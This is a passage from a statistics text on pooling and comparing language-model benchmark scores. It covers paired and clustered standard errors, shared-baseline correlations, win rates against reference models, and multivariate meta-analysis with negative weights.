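Miller gives formulas for comparing two models directly from their item results. For two models that answer the same n items, let dᵢ be the difference between their results on item i. The paired standard error is

SE_paired = √( variance of dᵢ / n ).

In the ten-item example, A and B differ only on items 7 and 8, so the variance of the differences is 0.16 and the paired standard error is 12.6 points. Treating the scores as independent would give √(160 + 240) = 20 points. The paired standard error also follows from three summary numbers,

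SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × ρ_item ),

and Miller recommends that technical reports publish the correlation so that readers can use this formula. Rearranged, it recovers a correlation that nobody reported:

ρ_item = ( SE_A² + SE_B² − SE_paired² ) / ( 2 × SE_A × SE_B ).

If a paper reports a paired comparison, an analyst can use it to fill in one off-diagonal cell of the covariance matrix without seeing the answers to individual test items.

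The paired formula needs item-level results, which many comparisons lack. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents software that calculates paired and clustered results from a table with one row per item and model, and applies it to nine models' published MMLU scores. Only total scores were available, so the analysis treated the models as if they had answered different questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The smallest gap was 0.8 points, between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. With 14,042 questions, that gap is 2.2 standard errors if the scores are independent, but it would be 3.1 if the two models' item results had a correlation of 0.5.

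All the formulas so far assume that the items are independent of each other. When they come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, Miller adds the products of deviations within each group:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the result on item i, s̄ is the average, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different items in the same group. If a model that does badly on one question about a passage usually does badly on the others, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If results within a group are unrelated, they cancel out. For a comparison of two models on grouped questions, the analyst applies the same formula to the differences dᵢ.

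Judging by Miller's standard errors, DROP's 9,622 questions were equivalent to about 1,040 independent ones, and MGSM's 2,500 to about 700. On RACE-H, a school-exam reading test, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points, so its 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages were equivalent to about 2,850 independent ones. Group size explains part of the difference, since RACE-H has about three questions per passage and DROP has sixteen. The correlation within groups also differs. Solving the design effect formula with average group sizes gives correlations of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H.

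Grouping also affects the covariance between two models' scores. Within each group, the analyst adds up A's deviations from its overall average, does the same for B, and multiplies the two sums. The covariance is the total of these products over all groups, divided by n_A × n_B. It can be positive even if the models have no question in common. For example, scores on two reading tests that ask different questions about the same passages both depend on which passages were chosen.

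It isn't always obvious what counts as a group. Kotawala asked whether MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions, had at least an 80% chance of detecting gaps as large as those observed between neighbouring models in its top ten. This requires a gap of at least 2.8 standard errors. Four of the nine gaps fell short when Kotawala treated the questions as independent, and six did when he grouped them by their 14 subjects. Grouping by subject suits someone who regards the subjects as a sample from a wider range, but not someone interested only in these 14. The estimate of how much the groups vary is also rough, because there are only 14 of them.

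### Many models on the same questions

With six models there are 15 pairs, and with 50 there are 1,225. The table of answers supplies every covariance directly, but a regression can summarise them in a few numbers. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's approach to any number of models with

result of model m on item i = μ + αₘ + δᵢ + γᵢₘ.

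Here μ is the overall average, αₘ is how far model m's accuracy lies above or below it, δᵢ is how easy item i is for all the models, and γᵢₘ is everything else. The αₘ are fixed effects, which the analyst estimates separately for each model. The δᵢ are random effects, which the analyst treats as draws from a distribution and describes by their variance. A regression with both kinds is a mixed model. Every language model that answers item i shares δᵢ, so the variance of δᵢ is the item-level covariance c for all pairs of language models. If the questions are grouped, the regression has another random effect for each group. With two language models, the regression gives the same results as Miller's paired formula, and it matches the clustered formula if all groups have the same internal correlation.

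Mandujano Reyes tested this on six open models of about seven billion parameters each, using their published answers to 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. The models' accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. The initial regression had a random effect for the 14 subjects but none for individual questions, so it treated each question's difficulty as independent noise for each model, although all six answered the same questions. Its residual variance was 0.1834 per answer, which gives a standard error of √(2 × 0.1834/1,497) = 0.0157 for the difference between two models. Adding a random effect for each question reduced the residual variance to 0.1265 and the standard error to 0.0130, close to the typical 0.0128 from Miller's paired formula. The subject effect barely helps, because every model answered questions from every subject.

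The full regression estimates a variance of 0.0106 between subjects and 0.0572 between questions within a subject. Two models answering the same question share both components of variance, so the item-level correlation is (0.0106 + 0.0572)/(0.0106 + 0.0572 + 0.1265) = 0.35. If the questions are independent draws, the average of the six scores has a standard error of 0.77 points. Treating the six scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.47 points.

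The regression assigns this one correlation to all 15 pairs, even though the correlation varies between pairs. Miller's paired formula gives a standard error of 0.0113 for Yi-6B against Yi-6B-Chat, a version of the same model trained for conversation, and 0.0140 for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat against Mistral-7B-v0.1. These figures imply an item-level correlation of about 0.5 for the related models and 0.26 for the unrelated ones. If a pool contains several versions of one model, it's safer to calculate each covariance from the table of answers. The regression is more useful when some models have answered only some of the items.

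Testing many pairs also produces false findings. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 questions, and uncorrected paired tests found at least one significant difference in 19% of 2,000 repetitions. The rate would be 26% for six independent tests at the 5% level, but tests that share a model tend to give false positives together. Among the six real models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before a correction for multiple tests, and three did afterwards. With standard errors from the regression, only two remained significant after correction, because the third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033.

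### Adding covariance on purpose

Since a positive covariance makes a comparison more precise, evaluators can try to create more of it. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to its probability. Normally each model uses its own random numbers. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) let models share them. At each step, the software adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and selects the token with the highest total. If two models get the same random numbers and have similar probabilities, they will usually select the same token. Each model still produces every response with its usual probability, so its expected score doesn't change.

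Suppose two models answer a question with two possible answers. The weaker model is right with probability 0.5 and the better one with probability 0.6. With independent draws, the variance of the difference between their results is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49. With shared draws, the better model is right whenever the weaker one is, so the probability that both are right is 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2, and the variance of the difference falls to 0.49 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.09.

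The gain from shared draws depends on how similar the models are. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with one billion and three billion parameters on MMLU's college computer science questions, and shared draws achieved the same error with 40% fewer samples. The reduction was as high as 75% for closely related models and almost zero for very different ones. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) examines shared random seeds in economic simulations, where the seed determines the whole course of an agent's training. It proves that the gain depends on the covariance between the outcomes, and that a negative covariance would make the comparison less precise.

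Sharing random draws makes an average of the scores less precise. In the two-answer example, the variance of the average rises from 0.12 to 0.22. The models' answers also no longer vary independently, as analysts usually assume, so repeated answers reduce the noise in the average more slowly than expected. For now this mostly affects results from a single laboratory, because the method requires control over the random draws and models that use the same set of tokens.

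Using shared draws to reduce scoring can also limit what others can pool later. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with updated versions of itself, using a related method to make their responses coincide. If two versions give the same response, its score cancels out of the difference, so nobody needs to grade it. For two small models, this removed 56% and 90% of the scoring that was left after reusing scores for repeated responses. The differences remain exact, but a laboratory that reports only these differences may never have measured the versions' own scores.

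Shared draws can change what a result measures. Some evaluations report a win rate, the share of questions on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. With shared draws, similar models give more identical responses, which count as ties, so their win rates fall. In Corvelo Benz and colleagues' test, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed version of it tied for first place with independent draws, but the original ranked first alone with shared draws. Win rates from the two procedures estimate different quantities, so they don't belong in the same average unless the analyst models the difference.

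### Why further items add less information

Adding items, the usual way to reduce noise in a score, helps only up to a limit when the items are dependent, just as averaging does when results are correlated. If every pair of items in a test has correlation r, the score can't be more precise than one from 1/r independent items, however many items the test has.

Such a ceiling exists when the new items are translations of existing problems, but not when they are new problems. MGSM's 250 problems, each in ten languages, give about as much precision as 700 independent questions. Adding 250 new problems in the same languages would raise that to about 1,400. Translating the existing problems into ten more languages would raise it only to about 780, if the new translations behaved like the existing ones. Even with unlimited translations, it would stay below about 880.

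Weaker dependence is harder to assess when the items don't fall into obvious groups. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures the correlation between pairs of items that remains after allowing for each model's overall ability. The average was 0.004 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, and 0.002 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. About 1% of HellaSwag's pairs exceeded 0.20. The paper concludes that the items are close to independent, which is fair for most individual pairs. But HellaSwag has 10,042 items and therefore about 50 million pairs. If every pair had a correlation of 0.004, even an unlimited number of items would measure a model's general ability no more precisely than 250 independent ones. HellaSwag's real limit could be very different, because a small error in so small an average would change the result greatly. Still, an average correlation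 near zero is not enough to show that a long test is as precise as its length suggests.

The limit is much lower when the extra observations are repeated judgments of a single response. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models repeatedly judged whether the same responses were correct. For the model with the most strongly correlated judgments, ten judgments of a response were worth 1.116 independent ones and twenty were worth 1.123, and more judgments could not raise this above 1.130. Even for the model with the least correlated judgments, the limit was 1.99.

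## Errors shared through a common baseline model

When several contrasts subtract the same baseline score, any error in that score shifts all of them by the same amount. How strongly the contrasts are correlated as a result depends on how precise the baseline score is and, if the models answered the same items, on how similar their results are.

### The covariance of two contrasts

Let a₁ and a₂ be the measured scores of two systems and b the measured score of the baseline. The contrasts are a₁ − b and a₂ − b, and their covariance has four terms:

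covariance of the contrasts = cov(a₁, a₂) − cov(a₁, b) − cov(a₂, b) + v_b,

where v_b is the variance of the baseline's score. If the errors of the three scores are independent, the first three terms are zero and only v_b remains. Each contrast has variance v_a + v_b, where v_a is the variance of a system's score, so

correlation of the contrasts = v_b / (v_a + v_b).

The correlation is 0.5 if all the scores are equally noisy. If the laboratory measures the baseline more precisely, so that v_b is a quarter of v_a, the correlation falls to 0.2.

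Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states this result as a proposition about m systems that share one baseline. Putting the correlation into the design effect and simplifying gives

variance of the average contrast = v_a/m + v_b.

An analyst who treats the contrasts as independent calculates (v_a + v_b)/m instead. That formula divides the baseline's variance by m, although the laboratory measured the baseline only once.

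The proposition assumes that the scores have independent errors. This holds for benchmark accuracy, where the only error comes from randomness in each model's answers, but not for generalized accuracy if the systems and the baseline answered the same items, as they usually do.

### Systems and baseline tested on the same items

When all the models answer the same items, the three covariances in the formula are usually positive. Suppose every score has the same variance v. Let φ_a be the item-level correlation between two systems, and φ_b the item-level correlation between each system and the baseline. With full overlap, these are also the correlations between the scores, so

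covariance of the contrasts = v(1 + φ_a − 2φ_b),

variance of each contrast = 2v(1 − φ_b),

correlation of the contrasts = 1/2 + (φ_a − φ_b) / (2(1 − φ_b)).

If φ_a and φ_b are equal, the correlation is again one half, whatever their value. Each score's error has a part common to all the models, because the items were easy or hard for everyone, and a part of its own. Subtracting the baseline's score removes the common part but leaves the baseline's own part in every contrast, and that part is as large as each system's own part. Shared items therefore make every contrast more precise but don't change the correlation between contrasts.

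In the proof of the proposition, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi remarks that shared items give the systems' scores a positive covariance, which raises the correlation between contrasts above v_b/(v_a + v_b). The remark omits the covariance between each system and the baseline, which shared items also make positive and which is subtracted twice in the formula. With equal variances, the correlation rises only if φ_a exceeds φ_b, meaning that the systems' scores correlate more strongly with each other than with the baseline's.

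Among the six small models that Mandujano Reyes compared, the item-level correlation was about 0.5 between two versions of the same model and 0.26 between an unrelated pair. If two versions of one model were measured against an unrelated baseline, their contrasts would therefore have a correlation of 0.5 + 0.24/1.48 = 0.66. If the correlation were instead 0.26 between the two systems and 0.5 between each system and the baseline, the contrasts would have a correlation of 0.26. The correlation can even be zero, for example with φ_b = 0.8 and φ_a = 0.6, when each system is the baseline plus a change of its own and the changes affect results in unrelated ways. Multi-agent systems that combine many answers may well resemble each other more than they resemble a single pass by one model, so the remark could be true of many of the studies it concerns, but it isn't true in general.

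Rerunning the baseline removes only part of the correlation, because some items suit the baseline unusually well or badly in both papers. Suppose two papers test different systems on the same items and each runs the baseline itself. Each score has variance v, all item-level correlations between different models are 0.5, and two thirds of each score's variance comes from the items, as on the software benchmarks in Wang's data. The two baseline scores then have a covariance of 0.67v, and the contrasts have a covariance of v(0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.67) = 0.17v. Since each contrast has variance v, their correlation is 0.17. It would be 0.5 if the second paper had copied the first paper's baseline score.

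### Five systems and one baseline

Suppose a paper compares five systems with one baseline on 500 items. All six models score near 60%, and every item-level correlation is 0.5. Each score has a standard error of √(0.24/500), or 2.19 percentage points. With φ_b = 0.5, the variance of a contrast is 2v × 0.5 = v, so each contrast also has a standard error of 2.19 points.

The five contrasts have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, so the design effect is 3 and the standard error of their average is 2.19 × √(3/5) = 1.70 points. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of only 2.19/√5 = 0.98 points. If the average improvement is 2.5 points, the correct 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 5.8, while the naive one runs from 0.6 to 4.4. Testing more systems on the same items could not bring the correct standard error below 1.55 points.

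Many analysts also ignore the shared items, which causes an error in the opposite direction. They calculate the standard error of each contrast as √2 × 2.19 = 3.10 points.

| | Ignoring the shared items | Allowing for the shared items |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasts treated as independent | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Shared baseline taken into account | 2.40 | 1.70 |

*Standard error of the average of five contrasts, in points. The correct value is 1.70.*

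Making both mistakes gives a standard error of 1.39 points, which is closer to the true value than making only one. An analyst who accounts for pairing in the individual contrasts, but corrects nothing else, gets 0.98. With these correlations, the two mistakes cancel exactly for three systems. For 20 systems, making both gives 0.69 points, while the true standard error is 1.59. The same method may therefore produce a reasonable-looking pooled result in a small study and a badly overconfident one in a large study.

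An analyst with the item-level results can get the correct standard error without estimating a correlation, by averaging the five systems' results on each item and subtracting the baseline's. The standard error of the mean of those 500 differences is 1.70 points. A bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on randomly redrawn or reweighted data, also works if it treats the baseline the same way in every comparison. *Testing Treatment Effect Heterogeneity with Functional Outcomes* (2026) describes one for experiments in which several treatment groups share a control group. This bootstrap gives each control observation a random weight and uses the same weights in all the comparisons, which reproduces the dependence between them. For a benchmark, the analyst would draw one random set of items per repetition and recalculate all five contrasts from it. Drawing a separate set for each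 contrast would again give the understated standard error of 0.98 points.

The laboratory can also reduce the error itself by running the baseline more often. If, as before, a third of each score's variance comes from variation in the answers, four more runs of the baseline would reduce the standard error of the average contrast from 1.70 to 1.26 points. Testing four more systems instead would reduce it only to 1.63.

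Comparing the two systems with each other removes the baseline's error, because subtracting one contrast from the other leaves a₁ − a₂. In the example, this difference has a standard error of 2.19 points, while treating the two contrasts as independent would give 3.10. Wang points out that this affects leaderboards that put an error bar on each model's result against a reference, since two models may be very similar to each other and very different from the reference. If two systems had an item-level correlation of 0.9, the difference between them would have a standard error of only 0.98 points, but each one's contrast with the baseline would still have a standard error of 2.19. In general, no single error bar per model is correct for both comparisons.

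### Win rates against a reference model

Open-ended tasks such as writing an email have no answer key, so evaluators often report win rates, usually with another language model as the judge. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two widely used benchmarks, compare every model with one fixed reference model. The reference affects a win rate the way a baseline affects a contrast, even though a win rate involves no subtraction. If the reference model writes a poor response to a question, every model is more likely to win on that question.

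Suppose two models and the reference are equally good, and the quality of each response is an independent draw from the same distribution. Each model then beats the reference on half the questions, and both beat it on the third of questions where its response is the worst of the three. The item-level covariance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and dividing by the item variance of 1/4 gives a correlation of 1/3. On 750 questions, one win rate has a standard error of 1.83 points. The average of ten such win rates has a standard error of 1.15 points, twice the 0.58 points that the independence formula gives.

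The choice of baseline also affects how well the prompts distinguish the other models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai et al., 2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0 and compared the resulting rankings with one based on all 231 pairs of models. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, was the worst baseline. On about 500 prompts it beat every other model, so those prompts gave little information about how the others compare. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the rank correlation with the all-pairs ranking was 0.14 lower for o3 than for the best baseline. Baselines from the middle of the ranking generally did better than those at either end.

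Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the reference, counting a slight loss and a clear loss as different. On average over pairs of models, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the reference and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share. If one of two models does better on 55% of the informative prompts, a one-sided test needs 617 informative prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That takes about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 or 1,010 with o3 Mini, and the benchmark has 750.

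A very strong reference also makes the models' win rates correlated. Suppose every model loses on the same 500 of 750 prompts and wins 45% of the other 250, independently of the other models. Each model then has a win rate of 15%, and the item-level correlation between any two models is 0.35, entirely because they can win only on prompts where the reference is weak.

### When the reference changes

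Win rates against a shared reference have correlated errors, but pooling win rates against different references has a more basic problem, because they measure different things. If one laboratory reports that its model beats an old reference 80% of the time, and another reports that its model beats a new reference 55% of the time, the average of 67.5% does not estimate either model's win rate against either reference.

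The usual way to put such results on one scale is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength β and assumes that

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + exp(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

Under this model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If a system beats reference R₁ 60% of the time and R₁ beats R₂ 60% of the time, the system's odds against R₂ are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a win rate of 69%. An analyst could convert all the results against R₁ this way and pool them with results against R₂, but every converted result would then contain the error in the comparison between R₁ and R₂. If that comparison used 750 prompts, it adds a shared error of about 1.6 points to a win rate near 69%, and pooling more converted results won't reduce it.

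The conversion also requires the judge's preferences to be transitive: a judge that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested this with 20 models on AlpacaEval in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). In four groups of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences violated transitivity on 4% to 8% of the instructions, most often when the models were similar in quality. The preferences of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, violated it on 21% to 23%.

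After averaging over all the instructions, Xu and colleagues found no complete cycles with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, but the win rates were still not fully consistent. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the contestants, won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts 68% for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the observed figure was 72%. When each of the 20 models served as the reference in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. On average, two of these rankings placed 61% of the models in the same position. Some of this movement would occur even with a perfectly consistent judge, because models of nearly equal quality change places by chance and each swap alters two ranks.

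A tournament in which every model meets every other removes the dependence on one reference. When Xu and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry model to such a tournament, the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, after a correction for judges' preference for long responses. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues needed 173,250 judgments per judge to compare all pairs of their 22 models, against about 16,500 with one reference. They recommend comparing all pairs in groups as small as three models, where this takes no more judgments than comparing each model with an outside reference. They accept a fixed reference when there is a natural one, such as a newly trained model that researchers want to compare with existing ones, provided that nobody uses the results to compare the other models with each other.

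### Simple repairs and what they lose

Medical researchers have long dealt with trials that compare several treatments with one control group. Entering each comparison separately in a pooled analysis counts the control patients more than once, which still happens in published work. The commentary *The effect of acupuncture on blood glucose control* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) criticises a review of 21 trials for this error. In one trial, two kinds of acupuncture were compared with the same conventional treatment group, and the review entered them as two independent comparisons. The Cochrane handbook lists several corrections, most of which can be adapted to AI results.

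One way to handle a shared baseline is to merge the systems compared with it. Cochrane recommends the equivalent for clinical trials, combining the treatment groups, in most situations. *Multiarm studies and how to handle them in a meta‐analysis* (Axon, Dwan and Richardson, 2023) gives a made-up trial in which 21 of 49 people lose weight on a diet taught in person, 15 of 47 on the same kind of diet taught online, and 10 of 52 without a diet. Merging the two diet groups gives a comparison of 36 of 96 against 10 of 52. Doing the same in the five-system example would compare 2,500 answers with 500 and treat them all as independent. The resulting standard error of 2.40 points is too large, because the method assumes that every group contains different people, while the AI systems all answer the same 500 items. Averaging the systems' scores on each item before comparing them with the baseline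 gives the correct standard error of 1.70 points. Both methods hide whether some systems improved more than others.

**Keeping one contrast** is valid if the analyst chooses the system before seeing the results, but it discards the other four systems' results and has a standard error of 2.19 points. Cochrane warns that the results may influence the choice. If all five systems are equally good and the analyst keeps the one with the highest score, the reported improvement will be about 1.8 points too high on average.

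**Splitting the baseline's sample.** The analyst can divide the control group among the comparisons so that each patient counts only once. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* objects that this violates the randomization of the control patients, and Cochrane notes that the comparisons remain correlated. The correlation is clear when the analyst divides only the sample size and still uses the full group's average in every comparison. With a benchmark, the analyst can divide the items themselves, assigning a different 100 of the 500 to each system and comparing it with the baseline on those items alone. The five contrasts are then independent if the items are, but their average has a standard error of 2.19 points because the analysis discards four fifths of each system's answers.

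**Inflating the standard errors.** Rücker, Cates and Schwarzer (2017), in *Methods for including information from multi-arm trials in pairwise meta-analysis*, keep the full control group in every comparison and multiply each standard error by √(k/2), where k is the number of groups including the control. They derive this factor by assuming that the groups contain different people and have equal standard errors. Five systems and a baseline make six groups, so the factor is √3. In the example, this raises each standard error from 2.19 to 3.79 points, and pooling the contrasts as if they were independent then gives the correct 1.70. The method also works on shared items when φ_a and φ_b are equal, because the correlation between contrasts is still one half. If φ_a were 0.7 and φ_b 0.5, the correlation would be 0.7 and the true standard error 1.91, so the factor would be too small.

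Rücker and colleagues applied the corrections to a trial comparing three doses of a herbal medicine with placebo. The outcome was the risk of not recovering within a week. Merging the doses gave a risk ratio of 0.96 with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 1.03, and inflating the standard errors gave the same ratio with an interval from 0.89 to 1.04. Counting the placebo group three times without a correction would have given an interval from 0.91 to 1.02. The approximate inflation factor suits groups of similar size, as these were. Rücker and colleagues also provide an exact factor for groups with different standard errors.

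The inflated standard errors can't be used to judge whether the systems differ from each other. In the example, estimation error alone scatters the contrasts around their average by about 1.55 points, but someone using the inflated standard errors would expect 3.79. An estimate of heterogeneity could therefore miss real differences between systems, even if those differences had a standard deviation of almost 3.5 points.

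The analyst can model all the arms jointly, either by keeping all the contrasts and giving the model their covariances, or by fitting a network meta-analysis, which estimates the differences among all the systems and baselines at once. Joint modelling shows how the systems differ and lets studies with different baselines contribute. It requires either item-level results or a good estimate of each covariance. A network meta-analysis also needs comparisons that are consistent with one another, which is doubtful for win rates from an inconsistent judge. For the average of one study's contrasts, Cochrane expects joint modelling to give a similar result to merging.

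| Repair | Standard error in the example | Main loss or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Average the systems item by item | 1.70 | Hides differences between systems |
| Keep one contrast, chosen in advance | 2.19 | Discards four systems |
| Give each system its own 100 items | 2.19 | Discards four fifths of each system's answers |
| Multiply standard errors by √3 | 1.70 | Needs a correlation of one half; hides heterogeneity |
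| Model all the arms jointly | 1.70 | Needs the covariances or the item-level results |

A joint model also has to separate variation within a study from variation between studies. Cochrane explains that an ordinary random-effects model with several contrasts from one study assumes that effects vary as much within a study as between studies. But five variants of one prompting method tested by one team may differ much less than methods from five teams. One solution is to combine the contrasts within each study under a fixed-effect model and then pool the studies under a random-effects model.

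## Pooling with a covariance matrix: multivariate meta-analysis and overlap weights

In a pool of twenty results, some pairs may share items, some a baseline, and some both. The analyst can put all the variances and covariances into one matrix and pool the results in a single calculation. This gives the weights that make the pooled estimate most precise, and a standard error that accounts for every shared error in the matrix.

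### The model and its weights

Multivariate meta-analysis splits each result into three parts:

resultᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ.

Here μ is the mean of the true values, uᵢ is the heterogeneity (how far result i's true value lies from that mean) and eᵢ is the estimation error. The errors have covariance matrix S and the heterogeneity has covariance matrix T, so the results have covariance matrix V = S + T. In the simplest version, T has τ² on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

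The model takes S as fixed and known, as Jackson and colleagues point out. The analyst calculates S beforehand, for example from item-level answers, and the software then estimates only μ and T, so it does not correct a wrong S. In medicine, S usually has covariances only within each study, because different trials recruit different patients. When two AI papers use the same benchmark, S must also include a covariance between them.

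Once V is complete, generalized least squares gives the weighted average with the smallest variance:

pooled estimate = 1ᵀV⁻¹y / 1ᵀV⁻¹1,

variance = 1 / 1ᵀV⁻¹1,

where y is the column of results, 1 is a column of ones and V⁻¹ is the inverse of V. In practice, the analyst inverts the matrix and adds up each row of the inverse. Dividing each row total by the grand total gives the weights, and one over the grand total is the variance. If all the covariances are zero, these are the ordinary inverse-variance weights.

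With the optimal weights, every result's error has the same covariance with the error of the pooled estimate. If one result had a higher covariance than another, moving some weight from the first to the second would reduce the pooled estimate's variance. A result that overlaps heavily with others is already represented through them, so it gets less weight.

The three models with ten items each are a small example. Their scores had variances of 160, 240 and 240 squared points, and covariances of 120 (A and B), 80 (A and C) and 60 (B and C). The ordinary weights are 43% for A and 29% each for B and C, while the optimal weights are 47%, 21% and 32%. B and C are equally precise, but B gets less weight because it shares more error with A. The optimal weights give a standard error of 11.2 points. With the ordinary weights, the true standard error is 11.3 points, but the usual formula gives 8.3.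 Here the matrix helps almost entirely by correcting the standard error, and the better weights add very little.

These weights assume that the three scores estimate one true value, which is implausible for scores of 80%, 60% and 40%. The variance of the three scores is 400 squared points. Estimation error alone would account for the average variance (213) minus the average covariance (87), or about 127, which leaves about 273 for heterogeneity (τ²). Adding τ² to the diagonal of the covariance matrix evens out the weights to 36%, 30% and 34% and raises the standard error to 14.8 points. An analyst who ignores the covariances attributes 213 squared points to estimation error and only 187 to heterogeneity, and reports a standard error of 11.5 points.

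### Several means in one analysis

The model can also estimate several means together, such as the average gain from a prompting method in mathematics and in coding. Each study then has a column of results yᵢ and a matrix Vᵢ. If the studies are independent of each other and report every outcome, the pooled means are

(ΣVᵢ⁻¹)⁻¹ ΣVᵢ⁻¹yᵢ,

and their covariance matrix is (ΣVᵢ⁻¹)⁻¹. The matrix T now includes a covariance between the true gains in mathematics and those in coding.

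This lets analysts use incomplete studies. If the two gains usually go together, papers that tested only mathematics also contain some information about coding, which statisticians call borrowing strength. Jackson and colleagues describe 73 studies of a childhood cancer, in which far fewer studies reported on one genetic marker than on the other. When they assumed a within-study correlation of 0.95, the standard errors for the less reported marker fell by about 20%. They also note that the improvement in precision is usually small when every study reports every outcome.

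Borrowing strength requires an estimate of how the true effects vary together, and a small pool of studies may not contain enough data for one. Six studies examined whether a mutated gene predicts survival in throat cancer, but only three reported disease-free survival. Jackson and colleagues assumed a within-study correlation of 0.7 and fitted the model with two standard methods. The first estimated the correlation between the true effects at +1, and the second at −1. The pooled effect on disease-free survival was −0.32 (standard error 0.42) with the first method and −0.77 (standard error 0.26) with the second, so only the second was statistically significant.

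The multivariate model also assumes that results are missing for reasons unrelated to their values. Laboratories may break this assumption by leaving out benchmarks on which their AI model did badly. Borrowing strength can reduce the resulting bias if results on the reported benchmarks show which AI models are weak, but it can also spread bias from one benchmark's average to another's.

### Negative weights

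In the earlier example, two teams measured a model's accuracy at 70% and 75%, with standard errors of 1 and 2 points. The pooled estimate was 71% when the errors were treated as independent. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, their covariance is 0.8 × 1 × 2 = 1.6.

The ordinary weights are still 0.8 and 0.2, and the usual formula gives a variance of 0.80. The true variance is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.6 = 1.31. The first result alone has a variance of 1, so adding the second one has made the estimate less precise.

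Generalized least squares gives weights of 4/3 and −1/3. These weights attain a variance of 0.80, but the pooled estimate is 68.3%, which is below both results. This makes sense if the correlation is right, because good luck lifts both scores and usually lifts the second, noisier one further. The second score came out five points higher, which suggests that the luck was good and that the first score is also too high.

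| Assumed correlation | Weights | Pooled estimate | Claimed variance | True variance if ρ = 0 | True variance if ρ = 0.5 | True variance if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 71.0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 70.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 4/3 and −1/3 | 68.3% | 0.80 | 2.22 | 1.33 | 0.80 |

*Two results with variances of 1 and 4, in squared points.*

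For two results, the noisier one gets a negative weight whenever the correlation exceeds the smaller standard error divided by the larger, here 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the gap between the scores is uncorrelated with the more precise score's error, so the noisier result gets no weight. As the assumed correlation rises above 0.5, the claimed variance falls, reaching zero at a correlation of 1. Assuming a high correlation "to be safe" can therefore produce an overconfident answer. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the analyst assumes 0.8, the claimed variance is 0.80 but the true variance is 1.33.

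Negative weights are worth using only if the correlation comes from good data. If the correlation is a guess, dropping the noisier result is safer. The variance is then 1 whatever the correlation is, which in this example is at most 0.2 squared points higher than the variance with either of the other two sets of weights.

When a pool contains two benchmark scores based on independent items, each answered once and marked right or wrong, a negative weight is a sign of a mistake. The share of items that both models get right can't exceed the lower accuracy, so the item-level covariance is at most p_low × (1 − p_high). This is never more than the item-level variance, p(1 − p), of either model, and incomplete overlap only reduces the covariance of the scores. That covariance therefore can't exceed the smaller of the two scores' variances, so neither score should get a negative weight. The argument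 does not cover scores averaged over several answers per item, grouped items, or pools of three or more results, where negative weights can be legitimate.

Economics has a real example of a doubtful negative weight. Bom and Rachinger reanalysed studies of how much public capital, such as roads, adds to economic output. One study used US data for 1949–73 and had a standard error of 0.099, and another used data for 1949–67 and had a standard error of 0.154. By their formula, the two estimates have a covariance of 0.0133, which is larger than the first estimate's variance of 0.0097. Pooling only these two in a fixed-effect model would give the first a weight of about 1.5 and the second a weight of about −0.5.

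The second study's years all fall within the first study's period. If both had analysed the data in the same way, the second would add nothing and should get a weight of zero. Its standard error would also be about 0.114, because it has 19 years of data instead of 25. The reported standard error is larger, which suggests that the studies differed in some other way. That would make the true covariance smaller than the formula's. Bom and Rachinger add an estimated heterogeneity variance of 0.0059 to the diagonal in their analysis, which changes the weights for this pair to 87% and 13%. This removes the negative weight but does not make the covariance more accurate.

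### Overlap weights from published summaries

Bom and Rachinger designed their method, which they call generalized weights, for published studies whose raw data are unavailable. It needs only the standard errors, the sample sizes and the number C of shared observations:

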